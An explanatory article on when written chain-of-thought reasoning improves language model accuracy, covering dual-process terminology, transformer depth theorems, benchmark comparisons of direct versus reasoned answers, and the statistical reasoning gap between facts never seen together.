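# When explicit reasoning helps language models: the System 1 and System 2 comparison and the evidence by task

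## Two systems of thought and two ways for a language model to answer

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can answer a question immediately or write out intermediate steps first. Many researchers describe these two ways of answering with labels from psychology: System 1 for fast, automatic thinking and System 2 for slow, deliberate thinking.

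The comparison suggests that written steps should help a lot with questions that a person works out on paper but little with those a person answers at a glance. A model that searches for information would then need reasoning to compose the search query. To choose among the documents and take the answer from them, it would rely on what it already stores in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Written steps take time and money, so whether this prediction holds matters in practice. But nobody can test it until the labels "System 1" and "System 2" have fixed meanings, and writers on language models use them for at least three different things.

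### The bat and the ball

Theories of two kinds of thinking grew out of research on human reasoning in the 1970s and 1980s. The psychologist Keith Stanovich introduced the labels System 1 and System 2 in 1999, and Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularized them. *Old Wine in a New Bottle*, a comparison of the field's many terms, quotes the definitions most people now have in mind: System 1 works quickly, with little effort and no sense of voluntary control, and System 2 gives attention to effortful mental work such as complex computation.

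Frederick's *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005) contrasts recognising your maths teacher at the classroom door with finding the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places. Recognition is instant, and neither intelligence nor alertness affects it. The square root, 138.43, does not come to mind on its own, and finding it requires knowing a method and making the effort to apply it.

In his best-known example, the two kinds of thinking give different answers. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? The number that comes to mind is 10 cents. If that were right, the bat would cost $1.00, which is only 90 cents more than the ball. If the ball costs b dollars, the bat costs b + 1.00 and the two together cost 2b + 1.00 = 1.10, so b is 0.05, or 5 cents.

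Frederick gives several reasons to think that 10 cents comes to mind first, even for people who end up with the right answer. It is by far the most common wrong answer. In the margins of the answer sheets, he found 10 cents crossed out next to 5 cents, but never the reverse. People who answered 10 cents also thought the problem was easier. They guessed that 92 percent of others would solve it, while people who answered 5 cents guessed 62 percent. And people do much better on a similar problem whose numbers make a wrong answer less tempting, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. Frederick put the bat and ball problem into a test with two similar problems and gave it to 3,428 people, mostly students at American universities. A third of them got all three wrong, and 17 percent got all three right.

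### What defines the two types

Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, distinguish the features that define System 1 and System 2 processing from the features that only tend to accompany each. They reject the reading of their theory in which System 1 is quick and makes mistakes that the slower System 2 corrects.

Type 2 processing, their name for what others call System 2, has two defining features. It needs working memory, the small store in which a person holds and manipulates information while thinking, and it allows hypothetical thinking, in which a person entertains a supposition while keeping it separate from what they believe. Type 1 processing doesn't need working memory and is autonomous, meaning that it runs without deliberate control. Speed, consciousness and error are correlated with the two types but don't define them. For example, a person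 who quickly and casually applies a rule through working memory is still using Type 2 processing. Type 1 processing gives right answers wherever long practice has tied it to useful cues, and careful thought can introduce its own biases. *Emotion Beyond Bias* describes a development of the theory in which some logical intuitions are Type 1, which separates automaticity from error altogether.

Experimenters can use the definition to decide what to restrict when they test people's reasoning. One set of experiments that Evans and Stanovich describe used syllogisms, short arguments that people had to judge as valid or invalid. When an invalid argument had the believable conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes, 71 percent of people accepted it. Only 10 percent accepted an equally invalid argument with the unbelievable conclusion that some millionaires are not rich. When other experimenters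 hurried people or gave them something to hold in memory at the same time, logical accuracy fell and belief had more influence. Random guessing would have reduced the influence of belief as well as accuracy, so something that depended on working memory had been limiting that influence.

Evans and Stanovich argue that Type 1 processing supplies a default answer, which Type 2 processing may then change, as when someone crosses out 10 cents. Other theorists think the two types run side by side and compete.

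Both men gave up the labels System 1 and System 2 some years before that article. The labels suggest that the brain has exactly two systems, but the autonomous processes are many and varied. Other psychologists doubt that the distinction marks two separate kinds of process. *Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory* (2026) reports a proposal to speak of processing modes or clusters of characteristics instead. Writers on artificial intelligence have kept the labels, usually in the popular sense of fast and slow.

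### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It reads the question, computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again with the longer text. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, gives the standard formula. For a question x and an output y made up of n tokens,

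p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Each factor is the probability of one token given the question and everything written so far. Each token takes one pass through the network, so an output of n tokens takes n passes.

When a model answers directly, the first tokens of its output are the answer. To solve the bat-and-ball problem this way, it must arrive at "5" before it has written anything. With chain-of-thought, the usual name for written reasoning, the model first draws intermediate text r from p(r | x), where x is the question, and then draws an answer a from p(a | x, r). Once it has written the equation 2b = 0.10, it computes the answer from both the question and the equation, which leaves only a small step. A mistake in r affects the answer in the same way.

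*State over Tokens* (2025) defines reasoning tokens as those a model emits before its final answer, and points out that the model generates reasoning tokens and answer tokens in exactly the same way. They differ in their purpose and training. The answer has to be useful to a reader. When developers train a model only on whether its final answer is right, the reasoning tokens only have to help produce that answer and need not be a faithful account of anything.

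Researchers first got language models to reason in writing by prompting them. In 2022 Wei and colleagues showed models a few example questions with worked solutions, and the models then wrote out steps for new questions too. Kojima and colleagues found in the same year that an instruction to think step by step was often enough without the examples. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two remaining problems with prompted chains. Errors build up along the chain, and the model doesn't backtrack as people do when a line of thought fails. Researchers responded by using more computation on each question. They sampled many chains, had models correct their own drafts, or searched through a tree of possible steps.

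With reasoning models, developers moved much of this into training. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that succeed, to make the model write out long reasoning by default, so the user no longer has to ask for it. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025) are the best-known early examples. In 2025 developers also began to offer models with a thinking mode that the user can turn on or off, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen3. This switch lets researchers give the same model the same test with and without thinking.

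### Three ways to apply the labels

The terms most commonly describe how a model answers. Ji and colleagues call a model System 1 when it responds directly, with no visible intermediate process, and System 2 when it writes out its reasoning and solves the task in stages. They consider plain chain-of-thought only "weak" System 2 because its errors accumulate, and they say that sampling, self-correction and search make it strong.

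Other papers apply the two labels to tasks. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model's ratings of its own performance predict its mistakes, and whether the answer depends on the kind of task. It sorts 38 tasks into System 1 and System 2 by what a correct answer demands, regardless of subject matter, so recalling the formula for the area of a circle is System 1 even though it is mathematics. When a task mixes recall with reasoning, the label depends on the likely cause of failure. The task is System 1 if a model would fail for lack of knowledge, and System 2 if a model that knows all the facts could still make a mistake in the reasoning.

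The rule is sensible but hard to apply. For example, one task asks which element has one more proton than nitrogen. A model could know the answer outright, or recall that nitrogen has seven protons, add one and identify the element with eight. Three other language models sorted the tasks by majority vote. Their agreement, averaged over this and four other ways of classifying the tasks, was moderate, at 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The labels are consistent with ratings from the models under test, which reported more effort on System 2 tasks and more confidence on System 1 tasks. Part of that pattern could be circular, because language models produced both the labels and the ratings, and both may reflect how demanding a task looks. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings partly track surface features.

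Roitman applies the labels to whole models. He classes every model that generates text token by token as System 2, whether or not it writes any reasoning, because it works in sequence. His System 1 models, such as small spam classifiers and rerankers (which reorder search results by relevance), turn an input into a decision in one pass or a few. He makes the distinction for practical reasons, and puts these specialised models at 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision, compared with half a second to five seconds for a large language model. He calls the terminology an analogy and does not claim that either sort of model works like a human mind. *Program Distillation* (2026) makes a similar division. It assigns System 1 to world models, which represent an environment implicitly, and System 2 to language models and their chains-of-thought. It also adds a System 0 below these for the physics of a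 body and a System 3 above them for collective intelligence.

Applied to the same event, these rules can give different verdicts.

| What happens | By mode (Ji and colleagues) | By task (Bhattacharyya and colleagues) | By model (Roitman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model states the formula for the area of a circle at once | System 1 | System 1 | System 2 |
| The same model writes three paragraphs and then states the formula | System 2 | System 1 | System 2 |
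| The same model multiplies two four-digit numbers with no written steps | System 1 | System 2 | System 2 |
| A small classifier flags an email as spam in one pass | System 1 | System 1 | System 1 |

Only the spam filter gets the same label all three times. The labels can also differ for search, because "choosing documents is a System 1 job" might mean that the choice depends on recognition, that a model chooses just as well without written steps, or that a small reranker can do the work. Each of these could be true while the others are false.

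Researchers also do not always agree on whether a task belongs to System 1 or System 2. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for internal features of a model that are more active on one kind of task than on the other. Its System 2 set contains school arithmetic, a collection of hard reasoning problems and StrategyQA, a test of yes-or-no questions that take several unstated steps. *Reasoning on a Spectrum* (Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues, 2025) counts StrategyQA as commonsense reasoning, the category in which its System 1 models did better.

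Ziabari and colleagues use "System 1 model" in yet another sense. Their dataset holds 2,000 questions, each with a System 1 answer that follows a mental shortcut and a System 2 answer that reasons past it. When the question is whether a fasting diet works, the System 1 answer is based on the celebrities who follow it, and the System 2 answer on evidence and individual health. An expert wrote one example for each of ten shortcuts, GPT-4o generated the rest, and the expert reviewed and modified about a fifth of the responses. The researchers then trained models to prefer one style or the other. The two kinds of answer are almost equally long, averaging 82 and 84 tokens. In both, the model writes other text before its conclusion, so the results concern writing style at least as much as the presence of reasoning.

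In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) object to using the System 1 and System 2 labels for a language model's two ways of answering. They argue that a model's step-by-step text is more of the same generation, not a second system that checks the first. They are right that the same process generates both. But Evans and Stanovich define Type 2 processing by its use of working memory, and a model that reads back an equation it has written can keep an intermediate result in the text. Whether that justifies the label remains open, but experiments on written reasoning don't depend on the answer, since they need only a model that can answer with and without written steps.

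### Measuring what written reasoning adds

The usual measure is the reasoning gain, which is accuracy with written reasoning minus accuracy with a direct answer on the same questions. If a model gets 62 of 100 questions right directly and 80 right with a chain-of-thought, the gain is 18 percentage points. This is a net figure, so the chain-of-thought might have corrected 25 wrong answers and introduced 7 new errors. Someone deciding when to turn reasoning on would want to know about those 7.

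We can also use the counts of rescued and spoiled questions to estimate the uncertainty in the gain. If b questions are rescued and c are spoiled out of n, the gain is (b − c)/n and its standard error is about √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. For the invented numbers above, the standard error is 5.4 percentage points, so a 95 percent interval for the gain runs from about 7.5 to 28.5 points. With 30 questions in the same proportions, the interval would include zero, so small differences on tests of that size are weak evidence.

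A larger test does not fix a bad comparison. The most obvious flaw is comparing different models. A reasoning model may beat an ordinary one because it had better data or more training, but readers may credit the written steps. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested "instruct" and "reasoning" variants of Qwen 3 at the same size, but a difference between two such variants reflects all the differences in their training. Ziabari and colleagues start from the same two base models throughout, which is much better, although their preference training may change more than the style of reasoning. Switching one model's thinking mode on and off keeps the weights fixed, but the direct answers may still be unfairly weak if the developers put most of their effort into the thinking mode.

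Unequal computation is harder to remove because it is part of the method. A direct answer of 5 tokens takes 5 passes through the network, and a chain of 500 tokens takes 500. If accuracy rises, either the content of the steps or the extra computation may be responsible. One check is to give the direct arm a similar amount of computation by sampling a hundred direct answers and keeping the most common one. This helps when the model's errors are scattered, but not when it usually gives the same wrong answer, such as 10 cents. Ziabari and colleagues equalised the length of their training answers, but they did so because people and models tend to prefer longer text. In testing, their System 2 models still wrote more, so the two arms used different amounts of computation.

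The format of an answer can change the score without any change in what the model worked out. A direct answer is often a single letter or number, which a marking program can easily recognise. A chain of thought may end in a sentence the program cannot parse, or reach a length limit before its conclusion, and the program marks both as wrong. Ziabari and colleagues therefore let the model answer freely, then give it a second prompt with the question, its first response and format instructions, and ask for the answer in the required form. This recovers badly formatted answers, but it also lets the model reconsider the question. That could help direct answers more than reasoned ones and so make the measured gain from reasoning look smaller.

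A model may also reason when the prompt is meant to get a direct answer. Recent models have seen so much worked reasoning in training that they often explain themselves unasked, and Ziabari and colleagues note that language models tend to do this even with simple factual questions. Asking a plain question therefore does not reliably produce a direct answer. If a model writes out steps in both conditions, the measured gain shrinks towards zero, and a reader may conclude that reasoning does not help even though the experiment never tested the model without it. Instructions can also differ within one test suite. In the sample questions that Bhattacharyya and colleagues print from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the mathematics item tells the model to show its reasoning and the physics item tells it to give no explanation. That does not matter for predicting errors,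 which is their purpose, but the gap between the two scores would not measure how much reasoning helps in either subject.

A careful experimenter therefore reads the outputs or caps the direct answer at a few tokens, and reports how often the model followed the instruction to answer directly. With a reasoning model, even a one-word reply is weak evidence that the model skipped the reasoning, because many products hide the reasoning from the user. The model may have written two thousand tokens before that word, and only the token count will show this.

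## Calculation and logic: carrying out steps

Written reasoning raises accuracy most on arithmetic, algebra and other problems where each step uses the result of the one before. Part of the reason is that the network's structure limits how many dependent steps a model can carry out before it writes its first token.

### Layers and dependent steps

Almost all large language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. A transformer holds a list of numbers for each token and updates it in every layer. An operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network then processes the result. Each layer can use only what the layer below has produced, so a calculation that needs the result of another must happen in a higher layer. The number of layers therefore limits how long a chain of such calculations can be. A longer question doesn't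 allow a longer chain, because all its tokens go through the same layers in parallel.

Writing a token extends the sequence of steps a model can carry out. On the next pass, the model reads that token in at the bottom layer, so a result that had reached the top layer becomes available to every layer again. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe this in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* as an increase in the network's effective depth, which grows in proportion to the length of the written solution.

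Five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the cup in position 2. Someone swaps the cups in positions 2 and 5, then 1 and 3, then 5 and 4, then 4 and 1, then 3 and 2, then 1 and 5. A model that writes down the ball's position after each swap produces 5, 5, 4, 1, 1, 5. To write each number, it needs only the previous number and the next swap, however long the list is. A model that answers directly must work out the final 5 in a single pass.

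The network doesn't need a layer for every swap, though. It can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, all at the same time, and then combine the results in the same way until one rearrangement is left. Six swaps take three rounds and 1,000 swaps take ten, so a deep network could in principle answer quite long puzzles directly. But its number of layers is fixed, so a long enough list would need more rounds than it can carry out.

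### What the theorems prove

Feng and colleagues proved a precise version of this limit for two tasks, evaluating an arithmetic expression and solving a system of linear equations, both with whole numbers modulo a prime. They considered transformers with a fixed number of layers, realistic limits on numerical precision, and a width that grows at most polynomially with the length of the problem. For any such design, there is a problem size at which no choice of weights lets the model answer every problem correctly without writing out steps. If the model can write out the solution line by line, five layers are enough for arithmetic and four for the equations, and the width doesn't have to grow with the length of the problem.

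The proof compares a transformer with a logic circuit that has a fixed number of layers of gates, a class called TC⁰. Evaluating an expression takes a deeper circuit as the input gets longer. The impossibility result therefore rests on the conjecture, which most theorists accept, that these deeper circuits can solve problems that TC⁰ circuits can't. The obstacle is that some steps need the results of earlier ones, rather than the total amount of work, since a wide network can do many steps at once.

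In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved more generally that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can imitate any circuit of T gates if it may write T tokens. Each token is the output of one gate, which the model computes after using attention to look up the gate's inputs in the question or in the tokens it has already written. The construction also explains an earlier result by Wei and colleagues, who had a model print a row of dots in place of its reasoning and found that it did no better than when it answered directly. The dots gave the model extra passes but carried no intermediate result back to the bottom layer.

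How much a model gains from explicit reasoning depends on how many tokens it may write. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes this relationship for inputs of length n.

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ | Cannot follow every process that moves between a fixed set of states |
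| About log n | At most what a computer can do with a very small (logarithmic) memory | Still cannot decide whether one-way roads connect two towns |
| About n | Any process that moves between a fixed set of states | The ball and five cups |
| About n² | Some problems that need a search | Whether one-way roads connect two towns |
| Any power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time | Large systems of linear equations |

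The negative entries depend on conjectures like the one above, and the positive entries assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to the standard architecture. Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem on which a logarithmic number of steps would help. The extra steps from a few words of reasoning should therefore add little on a long problem.

All these theorems concern weights a model could have, which training may not find. Li and colleagues therefore trained transformers from scratch on four tasks, including a version of the cup puzzle with arbitrary rearrangements of five objects. Even shallow models learned this task when they wrote out the steps, but without written steps accuracy mostly stayed around 20 percent, the rate expected from guessing among five positions.

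Training on worked solutions also gives models more information about the task, which could explain their better results. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a third group of models to predict the intermediate results without letting them write those results down and read them back. These models did better than those trained only on final answers, but on the three tasks that are hard to do in parallel, they did much worse than the models that wrote their steps. On the fourth task, adding numbers modulo 7, which a network can do in parallel, shallow models in the third group handled inputs of moderate length. Written steps therefore matter when a calculation contains a long chain of dependencies and the model has no shortcut through it, rather than for arithmetic in general.

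### Where prompted reasoning raised accuracy

The theorems predict large gains on long calculations but not on questions that take only two or three steps, which fit easily into a network with dozens of layers. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test of where the gains appear. They call a problem symbolic if it maps naturally onto a formal system that people agree on. By this definition, "12 × 4" is symbolic, but the question of where on a river you can hold a cup upright and catch water on a sunny day is not, even though someone could force it into logical notation.

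"To CoT or not to CoT?" reviewed 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that tested the same model on the same dataset with and without chain-of-thought, for a total of 1,218 comparisons. Chain-of-thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, accuracy averaged 56.8 percent with chain-of-thought and 56.1 percent without. Even that 0.7-point difference may be too high, because researchers are more likely to publish a comparison when the method works.

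Some papers reported large gains outside mathematics and logic. Sprague and colleagues examined the ten largest and found that several involved calculation. A test of spatial navigation, for example, amounted to counting steps. The observation is fair, but they made it after seeing the results, and reclassifying an exception as symbolic stops it from counting against the theory. A few gains, such as one in judging whether a speaker is committed to a claim, remained unexplained.

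Their own experiment avoids part of this problem because they sorted the datasets by type themselves and ran every model on the same questions. They tested 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Llama, on 20 datasets, and prompted each model either to think step by step or to answer immediately. They also checked that the models told to answer immediately did so, and found that these answers nearly always began within the first 60 characters of the output.

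| Type of question | Direct answer (%) | Chain-of-thought (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |
| Soft reasoning (longer arguments in ordinary language) | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
| Mathematical | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |

Some effects are much larger than the averages. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 18.5 percent when answering directly and 85.4 percent with written steps. The mathematical average also includes GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Every model scored between 18 and 28 percent on GPQA with either prompt, and guessing would give 25 percent. The lack of a gain on GPQA shows only that these models, as prompted, could not do the questions at all.

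Across the first three rows of the table, Sprague and colleagues found a statistically significant gain in 59 of 182 combinations of model and dataset. Twenty-six of these gains were on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. To find out why, they separated the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. For Llama 3.1 70B, the 11 percent of MMLU questions with an equals sign accounted for 94 percent of the gain.

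However, that share is near the top of a wide range. The share was 58 percent for GPT-4o and only 10 percent for Llama 2 7B. Shares are hard to interpret when the total gain is only a few points, so it helps to convert them into the gain on each kind of question. For GPT-4o, written steps added about 23 points on questions with an equals sign and 2 points on the others. Llama 2 7B, the weakest model, gained about 6 points on both. The contrast is therefore strong for a capable model, but the gain on other questions isn't always zero. The equals sign often appears only in the model's response, so people can't use it to predict which questions will benefit.

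On MuSiQue, accuracy averaged 63.5 percent with direct answers and 62.4 percent with chain-of-thought across the 14 models. Six models did better with written steps and eight did worse. This result is more surprising because the questions require linking several facts, as in "What is the capital of the country whose scientist discovered penicillin?" One possible explanation, based on the theorems, is that a chain of a few links is short enough for the layers to handle. But length may not be the only factor, since written steps can also help a model combine facts that never appeared together in its training data (the statistical reasoning gap).

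On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions also take several steps, 10 of the 14 models did show a significant gain. Sprague and colleagues note that its creators designed it to reward breaking a question into parts. Explicit reasoning can therefore help without formal notation, but the need for several steps is evidently not enough to predict a gain.

### Planning a solution and executing it

A written solution both sets out what to calculate and carries out the calculation. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says that this overstates the number by 20 percent. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and the calculation gives 40.

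Sprague and colleagues separated the two jobs by having models first write the plan as a formal specification, which was a short Python program for mathematics and a set of logical formulas for logic. The model then either gave the answer immediately or worked through its plan step by step. In a third version, a program executed the plan. They compared these with ordinary direct answers and ordinary chain-of-thought. These are the accuracies for Llama 3.1 70B, in percent:

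| Dataset | Direct answer | Plan, then direct answer | Plan, then written steps | Chain-of-thought | Plan, then external solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 39.1 | 42.2 | 94.7 | 96.1 | 94.4 |
| GSM8K-Hard (same problems, larger numbers) | 12.8 | 15.8 | 49.7 | 47.8 | 68.0 |
| ContextHub, deduction | 50.0 | 53.5 | 65.5 | 67.5 | 91.7 |
| ContextHub, inferring causes | 58.9 | 63.1 | 65.6 | 62.2 | 73.9 |
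| FOLIO (logic in natural language) | 69.5 | 72.9 | 73.9 | 72.4 | 70.0 |

On GSM8K, the plan alone added 3 points, and executing it in writing added another 52. The other three models in this experiment showed the same pattern. This comparison also helps show whether the content of the steps matters or only the extra computation, a question left open in the discussion of measurement. A model that writes a whole program before its answer gets many extra passes through the network, but the program contains no intermediate results. Those passes added almost nothing to the score until the model also wrote down the values.

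Results on the logic datasets are less clear. When inferring causes in ContextHub, Llama 3.1 70B did slightly better by writing a plan and then answering directly than by using chain-of-thought. On FOLIO, all methods scored within 5 points of each other. Carrying out the steps accounts for most of the gain when the calculation is long and the plan is easy to write, as in school mathematics.

External solvers also depend on a good plan. On GSM8K-Hard, the solver beat chain-of-thought by 18 to 26 points for all four models, because a Python interpreter doesn't make mistakes with large numbers. It also won seven of the eight comparisons on ContextHub. But it lost to chain-of-thought for three of the four models on ordinary GSM8K, where the models seldom made arithmetic mistakes, and for all four on FOLIO. On FOLIO, the best model wrote formulas that the solver could not run in 17 percent of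 cases and the worst in 47 percent, and Sprague and colleagues replaced those answers with random guesses. They conclude that chain-of-thought is a poor but universal substitute for a solver. That universality is useful in practice because a model can work through a problem in words even when it can't translate it into a formal language.

### Models trained to reason

Sprague and colleagues studied models prompted to reason. Training models to reason may have extended the gains to other kinds of question. This is hard to test by switching a recent model's thinking mode on and off, because the model often still reasons with the mode off.

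*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, a model with thinking switched off still wrote 1,085 tokens on average and used the word "wait" 5,917 times in total. A different training recipe reduced these figures to 585 tokens and 522 uses without lowering accuracy.

In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how often six recent models still write out an inference when thinking is off or at its minimum. The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4, Gemini-3-Flash and three sizes of Qwen3. Another language model judged whether the text around each answer contained an actual inference, and five people who labelled a sample agreed with it 98.8 percent of the time. The models wrote out an inference in 99.7 percent of responses to open-ended mathematics problems, 46 percent of responses to multiple-choice questions and 5 percent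 of responses to yes-or-no questions. In mathematics, then, comparing a model's responses with thinking on and off mostly means comparing longer written reasoning with shorter written reasoning.

Lei and colleagues also tried two stronger ways to get a direct answer. In the first, they told the model to give the final answer without any reasoning. In the second, they began the model's response with "The answer is" and an opened answer box, so it had to answer immediately. They counted only the first answer in the box, even if the model later corrected itself. They used the second method with the Qwen3 models and DeepSeek, whose mean accuracies in percent were as follows.

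| Type of question | Thinking off | Told to give only the answer | Forced to answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 83.9 | 83.9 | 74.7 |
| Multiple choice | 77.7 | 72.7 | 59.9 |
| Open-ended mathematics | 83.8 | 71.6 | 32.8 |

The forced answers make reasoning look more useful than it is. On yes-or-no questions, the instruction had already removed virtually all visible inference without lowering accuracy. The further loss of 9 points can't come from missing steps, so the unnatural start to the response must have lowered accuracy itself. If it lowered accuracy by about as much in mathematics, roughly 42 of the 51 points lost there come from the missing steps. This is only a rough estimate, because some models left the box empty or unclosed, and that may have happened more often with harder questions.

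Even so, the main finding about mathematics holds. Lei and colleagues used GSM8K and MATH, a larger set of competition problems, both also used by Sprague and colleagues. On average, the 2024 models scored about 27 percent on these sets when answering directly and 67 percent with written steps. The newer models are much more accurate when they write out steps, but they still get most problems wrong when they have to answer first. Their correct direct answers do show that a network can do some of these calculations within its layers.

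The instruction to give only the answer is the better guide for multiple-choice questions. It reduced visible inference from 46 to 5 percent of responses and lowered accuracy by 5 points. That loss is close in size to the 4-point gain Sprague and colleagues found on knowledge questions, most of which were also multiple choice. *DynamicMind* (2025) reports a similar division in its comparison of fast, normal and slow modes of answering. The fast mode did reasonably well on commonsense questions but struggled with complex mathematics. On mathematics, the normal mode did nearly as well as the slow one with fewer tokens, so much of the gain on ordinary problems seems to come from writing some steps rather than very many.

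Some science questions require calculation or logic, and others don't. Sprague and colleagues found that chain-of-thought raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 40.5 to 64.0 percent on the chemistry questions in MMLU-Pro, many of which require calculation. Recent models also tend to write out steps on such questions without being asked. With its thinking mode off, Qwen3-32B wrote out an inference in 60 percent of its answers to MMLU questions in science, technology and mathematics, but in only 4 percent in the humanities.

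Lei and colleagues tested the effect of question format by rewriting multiple-choice questions with numerical answers, either as open-ended questions or as proposed answers to accept or reject. Qwen3-32B, with thinking off, wrote an inference in 87 percent of its responses to the originals, 90 percent for the open-ended versions and 37 percent for the yes-or-no versions. Its accuracy was 77.8, 52.6 and 78.9 percent respectively, although a guess is right half the time on the yes-or-no versions. The format of a question therefore affects both how much a model reasons and how well it does. Most of the mathematics sets that Sprague and colleagues used are open-ended, while most of their other sets offer options, so format could explain part of the contrast they found between mathematics and other tasks. It can't explain all of it, because the equals-sign comparison showed a gap of about 20 points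 for GPT-4o within a multiple-choice exam, and MuSiQue is open-ended but showed no gain.

Training seems to add the ability to recover from mistakes. If a model gets each step of a prompted chain right 98 percent of the time and never goes back, it gets all the steps of a 30-step chain right only 55 percent of the time. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models of 3 to 9 billion parameters with ordinary versions from the same families. GPT-4o marked failures in each written response, such as an invalid inference, a factual error or a skipped step. Among responses with at least one failure, the reasoning models still reached the right answer 41 percent of the time on MATH-500, compared with 18 percent for the ordinary models. On MMLU-Pro the figures were 17 and 6 percent.

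These figures have two weaknesses. The two groups of models differ in all their training, and some of the recoveries are luck, because a lucky guess counts as a failure with a right answer. A further test with Qwen3-4B controls for question difficulty by comparing eight responses to each of 250 mathematics problems. On the same problem, the reasoning version's accuracy was 27 points higher when it corrected itself than when it did not. For the ordinary version, the difference was 8 points. Execution in a reasoning model therefore includes some checking and repair, which the 2024 comparison of planning and execution hardly tested.

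The original finding is least well supported for logic. On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions in ordinary language, Nyandwi and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with a recovery rate of 11 percent for reasoning models and 25 percent for ordinary ones. They suggest that quickly recognizing a logical form helps on these questions. The weak results on FOLIO are consistent with this, since the main difficulty there may be interpreting the sentences rather than following a long deduction.

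Neither Lei and colleagues nor Nyandwi and colleagues tested programming. The theorems apply directly to predicting a program's output, because each line can depend on the ones before it. Writing a program is closer to planning, for which Sprague and colleagues found a smaller benefit than for carrying out steps, so a gain in predicting output would not guarantee a gain in writing programs.

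## Linking facts that were never seen together

The question "What is the climate of France's capital?" takes only two steps, so a network's limited depth shouldn't stop a model from answering it directly. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) describes an obstacle in the training data instead. Wikipedia's pages on countries name the capital and its pages on cities describe the climate, but a country's page seldom describes the climate of its capital. A model trained on these pages learns to connect France to Paris and Paris to an oceanic climate, but it may never learn to connect France directly to that climate. If it first writes that the capital of France is Paris, it can use the two connections it has.

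Prystawski and colleagues argue that intermediate steps help because training text is local. Each document covers a few closely related things and overlaps with other documents. A model therefore learns relations within a cluster of related things well, but learns those between distant clusters poorly. Writing an intermediate step lets the model go from one cluster to the next, though it adds no information about the world. They call the difference in accuracy with and without these steps a reasoning gap. The longer name "statistical reasoning gap" avoids confusion with research on retrieval, where "reasoning gap" means something else.

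### A chain of three variables

Suppose that A, B and C can each be 0 or 1, and that A is 1 half the time. B copies A with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the opposite value. C copies B in the same way. If A is 1, then C is 1 when both links copy or when both flip:

P(C=1 | A=1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Now suppose that every training example shows A with B or B with C, but never A with C. A model that has to predict C directly from A knows only that C is 1 half the time, so it falls back on 0.5. If it goes through B, it can use

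P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) · P(B | A), summed over the values of B,

and recover 0.82, because its training covered both factors. The formula works because A affects C only through B.

A model that writes out its reasoning writes one value for B and continues from there, instead of computing this sum. If it draws B and then C from the probabilities it has learned, it answers C=1 in 82 percent of attempts, which is the correct rate. But on any single attempt, it gives C=1 a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the value it wrote for B, so only an average over many attempts comes close to 0.82.

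With n links instead of two, the true probability is (1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2, which is 0.66 for five links and 0.55 for ten. A model that answers 0.5 is then almost right, so reasoning can improve its answer only slightly. The gap is therefore large only when two things are strongly related but rarely appear together.

### What the theorem proves

Prystawski and colleagues proved that the gap exists for a chain of any length. Each variable in the chain takes one of k values and depends directly only on the variable before it. Every training example shows two neighbouring variables. The learner is an idealised one that picks the distribution q with the lowest value of

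R(q) = H(p, q) + H(u, q).

H(p, q) is the cross-entropy, which penalises q for giving low probability to what the training distribution p produces. H(u, q) is the same penalty for the uniform distribution u, in which every sequence is equally likely. The second term therefore favours giving all values equal probability.

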